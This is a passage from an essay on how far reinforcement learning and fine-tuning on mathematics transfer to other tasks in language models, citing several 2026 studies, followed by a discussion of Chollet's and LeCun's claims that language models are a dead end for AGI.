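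Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but fine-tuning more than halved its average score on tasks that need little reasoning, while reinforcement learning raised it. Huan and colleagues measure this with a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, the index was +29 per cent after reinforcement learning and −41 per cent after fine-tuning.

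The gains in other reasoning need more caution because they depend heavily on one of the four tests. On that test, which covers planning, the original model scored only 10.7 per cent and both trained versions scored above 65. Such a large jump from either kind of training suggests that the original model may have failed for a simple reason, such as not giving its answers in the expected form. Without the planning test, the averages are 36.6 before training, 37.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 46.2 after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning still transferred, but by about 10 points rather than 21, and fine-tuning hardly transferred.

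Huan and colleagues think the difference arises because reinforcement learning changes the model less. It raises the probability of good solutions that the model already produces, whereas fine-tuning makes the model imitate another model's style throughout. They asked both versions to write a resignation email. The model's word choices departed from the original model's ranking at 14 points after reinforcement learning, compared with 158 after fine-tuning. Many of the words at those 158 points were "Wait" or "Hmm", reasoning words that the email didn't need.

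### What later experiments found

Follow-up work has confirmed that transfer happens but has not shown that it is reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' dataset. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming but did not help on every task. Fine-tuning did more damage overall than reinforcement learning, though on a test of graduate-level science the fine-tuned Qwen scored higher than the versions trained by reinforcement learning.

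To explain this, Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question the original model used three strategies, but after training all 16 attempts used the same one, which involved binary search.

They therefore treat reinforcement learning mainly as a change in which strategies a model prefers. In an idealised version of their theory, training keeps the strategies that the mathematics problems favour, drops the rest, and leaves the relative popularity of the survivors unchanged. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on some new task is then:

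P(works, after training) = P<sub>0</sub>(favoured and works) / P<sub>0</sub>(favoured)

Here P<sub>0</sub> is the model's probability before training. Suppose that on a new task the model used strategy A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, and that only B works. If training on the mathematics problems leaves only B and C, the chance of choosing B rises to 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. If it leaves only A and C, that chance falls to zero. The same training can therefore double a model's success on one task and eliminate it on another, depending on which strategies the tasks share.

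It is unclear whether such training teaches a model anything new. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the question. But a strategy that the original model used 5 per cent of the time would be absent from 44 per cent of such sets of 16 attempts, so some of these strategies may not be new. When Cheng and colleagues gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem, the trained versions often solved fewer mathematics problems than the originals, although they did better on a single attempt. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original Qwen rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024.

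Other 2026 experiments give conflicting results on how far transfer reaches. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on mathematics raised the score on a coding test by 24.4 points, training on web questions by 25.7, and training on chat requests by 23.8. The mathematics and web questions included almost no programming. Reasoning seems to have improved, because the share of answers with reasoning errors on a mathematics test fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20, while badly formatted answers were rare before and after. But since three such different kinds of training produced almost the same coding gain, that gain may owe little to anything specific to mathematics.

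*When Domains Interact* (2026) found that a smaller Qwen model got better at mathematics after training in any of four domains, but improved at logic and puzzles mainly when trained on them. Transfer can also work mostly in one direction. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several solutions. Training on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics.

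In these results, some improvements spread to other subjects, so the breadth of developers' efforts can't fully explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. But the improvements spread too unevenly for a single underlying ability to fully explain it either. All these models are also small by current standards, and they had been trained on text about programming and science before the mathematics training began. The experiments therefore show how training brings out and rearranges abilities that a model partly has, but not that training a model in mathematics alone could produce a general reasoner.

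### Whether a success can delay AGI

A narrow success can fail to be progress toward general intelligence, and some researchers think it can even hinder that progress by drawing effort into a dead end. Bar-Hillel (1959) made an early complaint about misdirected effort, but he blamed the more ambitious goal. He argued that the dream of fully automatic translation had led researchers and their sponsors to neglect a partly automated system they already knew how to build.

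Chollet and LeCun have made the argument about language models. In 2023 LeCun called them an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, and he later advised students who wanted to build such AI not to work on language models. Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had probably set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because its success had led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research and because excitement about language models had drawn attention and money away from other ideas.

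The complaint about secrecy could be right even if language models lead directly to AGI, so it isn't evidence that they are a dead end. The complaint about attention depends on numbers that are hard to obtain. If a field grows tenfold and nine tenths of its researchers work on language models, just as many people as before are working on everything else. The money that language models attract also pays for chips and software that other approaches can use.

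The early success of hand-written rules may have diverted researchers from neural networks and delayed deep learning by decades. Neural networks existed long before they dominated AI, and for much of that time most researchers worked on rules, which had produced the more impressive early programs. But Mitchell attributes the later success of neural networks to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Without the data and the chips, more researchers working on neural networks in 1975 might have achieved little.

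The best reply to Chollet is that systems built on language models now do well on all three versions of ARC-AGI, the tests he designed to measure an ability that he thought language models lacked.

The breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 came when developers trained models to reason at length, not when they made them larger, so he can fairly answer that this was a new idea which language models had delayed. But the developers applied the new training to existing language models, which supplied the knowledge and the first rough attempts at reasoning, so language models are a poor example of a dead end.

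LeCun's objection is harder to test in this way. He thinks that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and a grid of coloured cells has little in common with the physical world. Evidence for his view would be a robot with a different kind of network learning ordinary housework from video and practice, while robots controlled by language models still could not do it after far more training.
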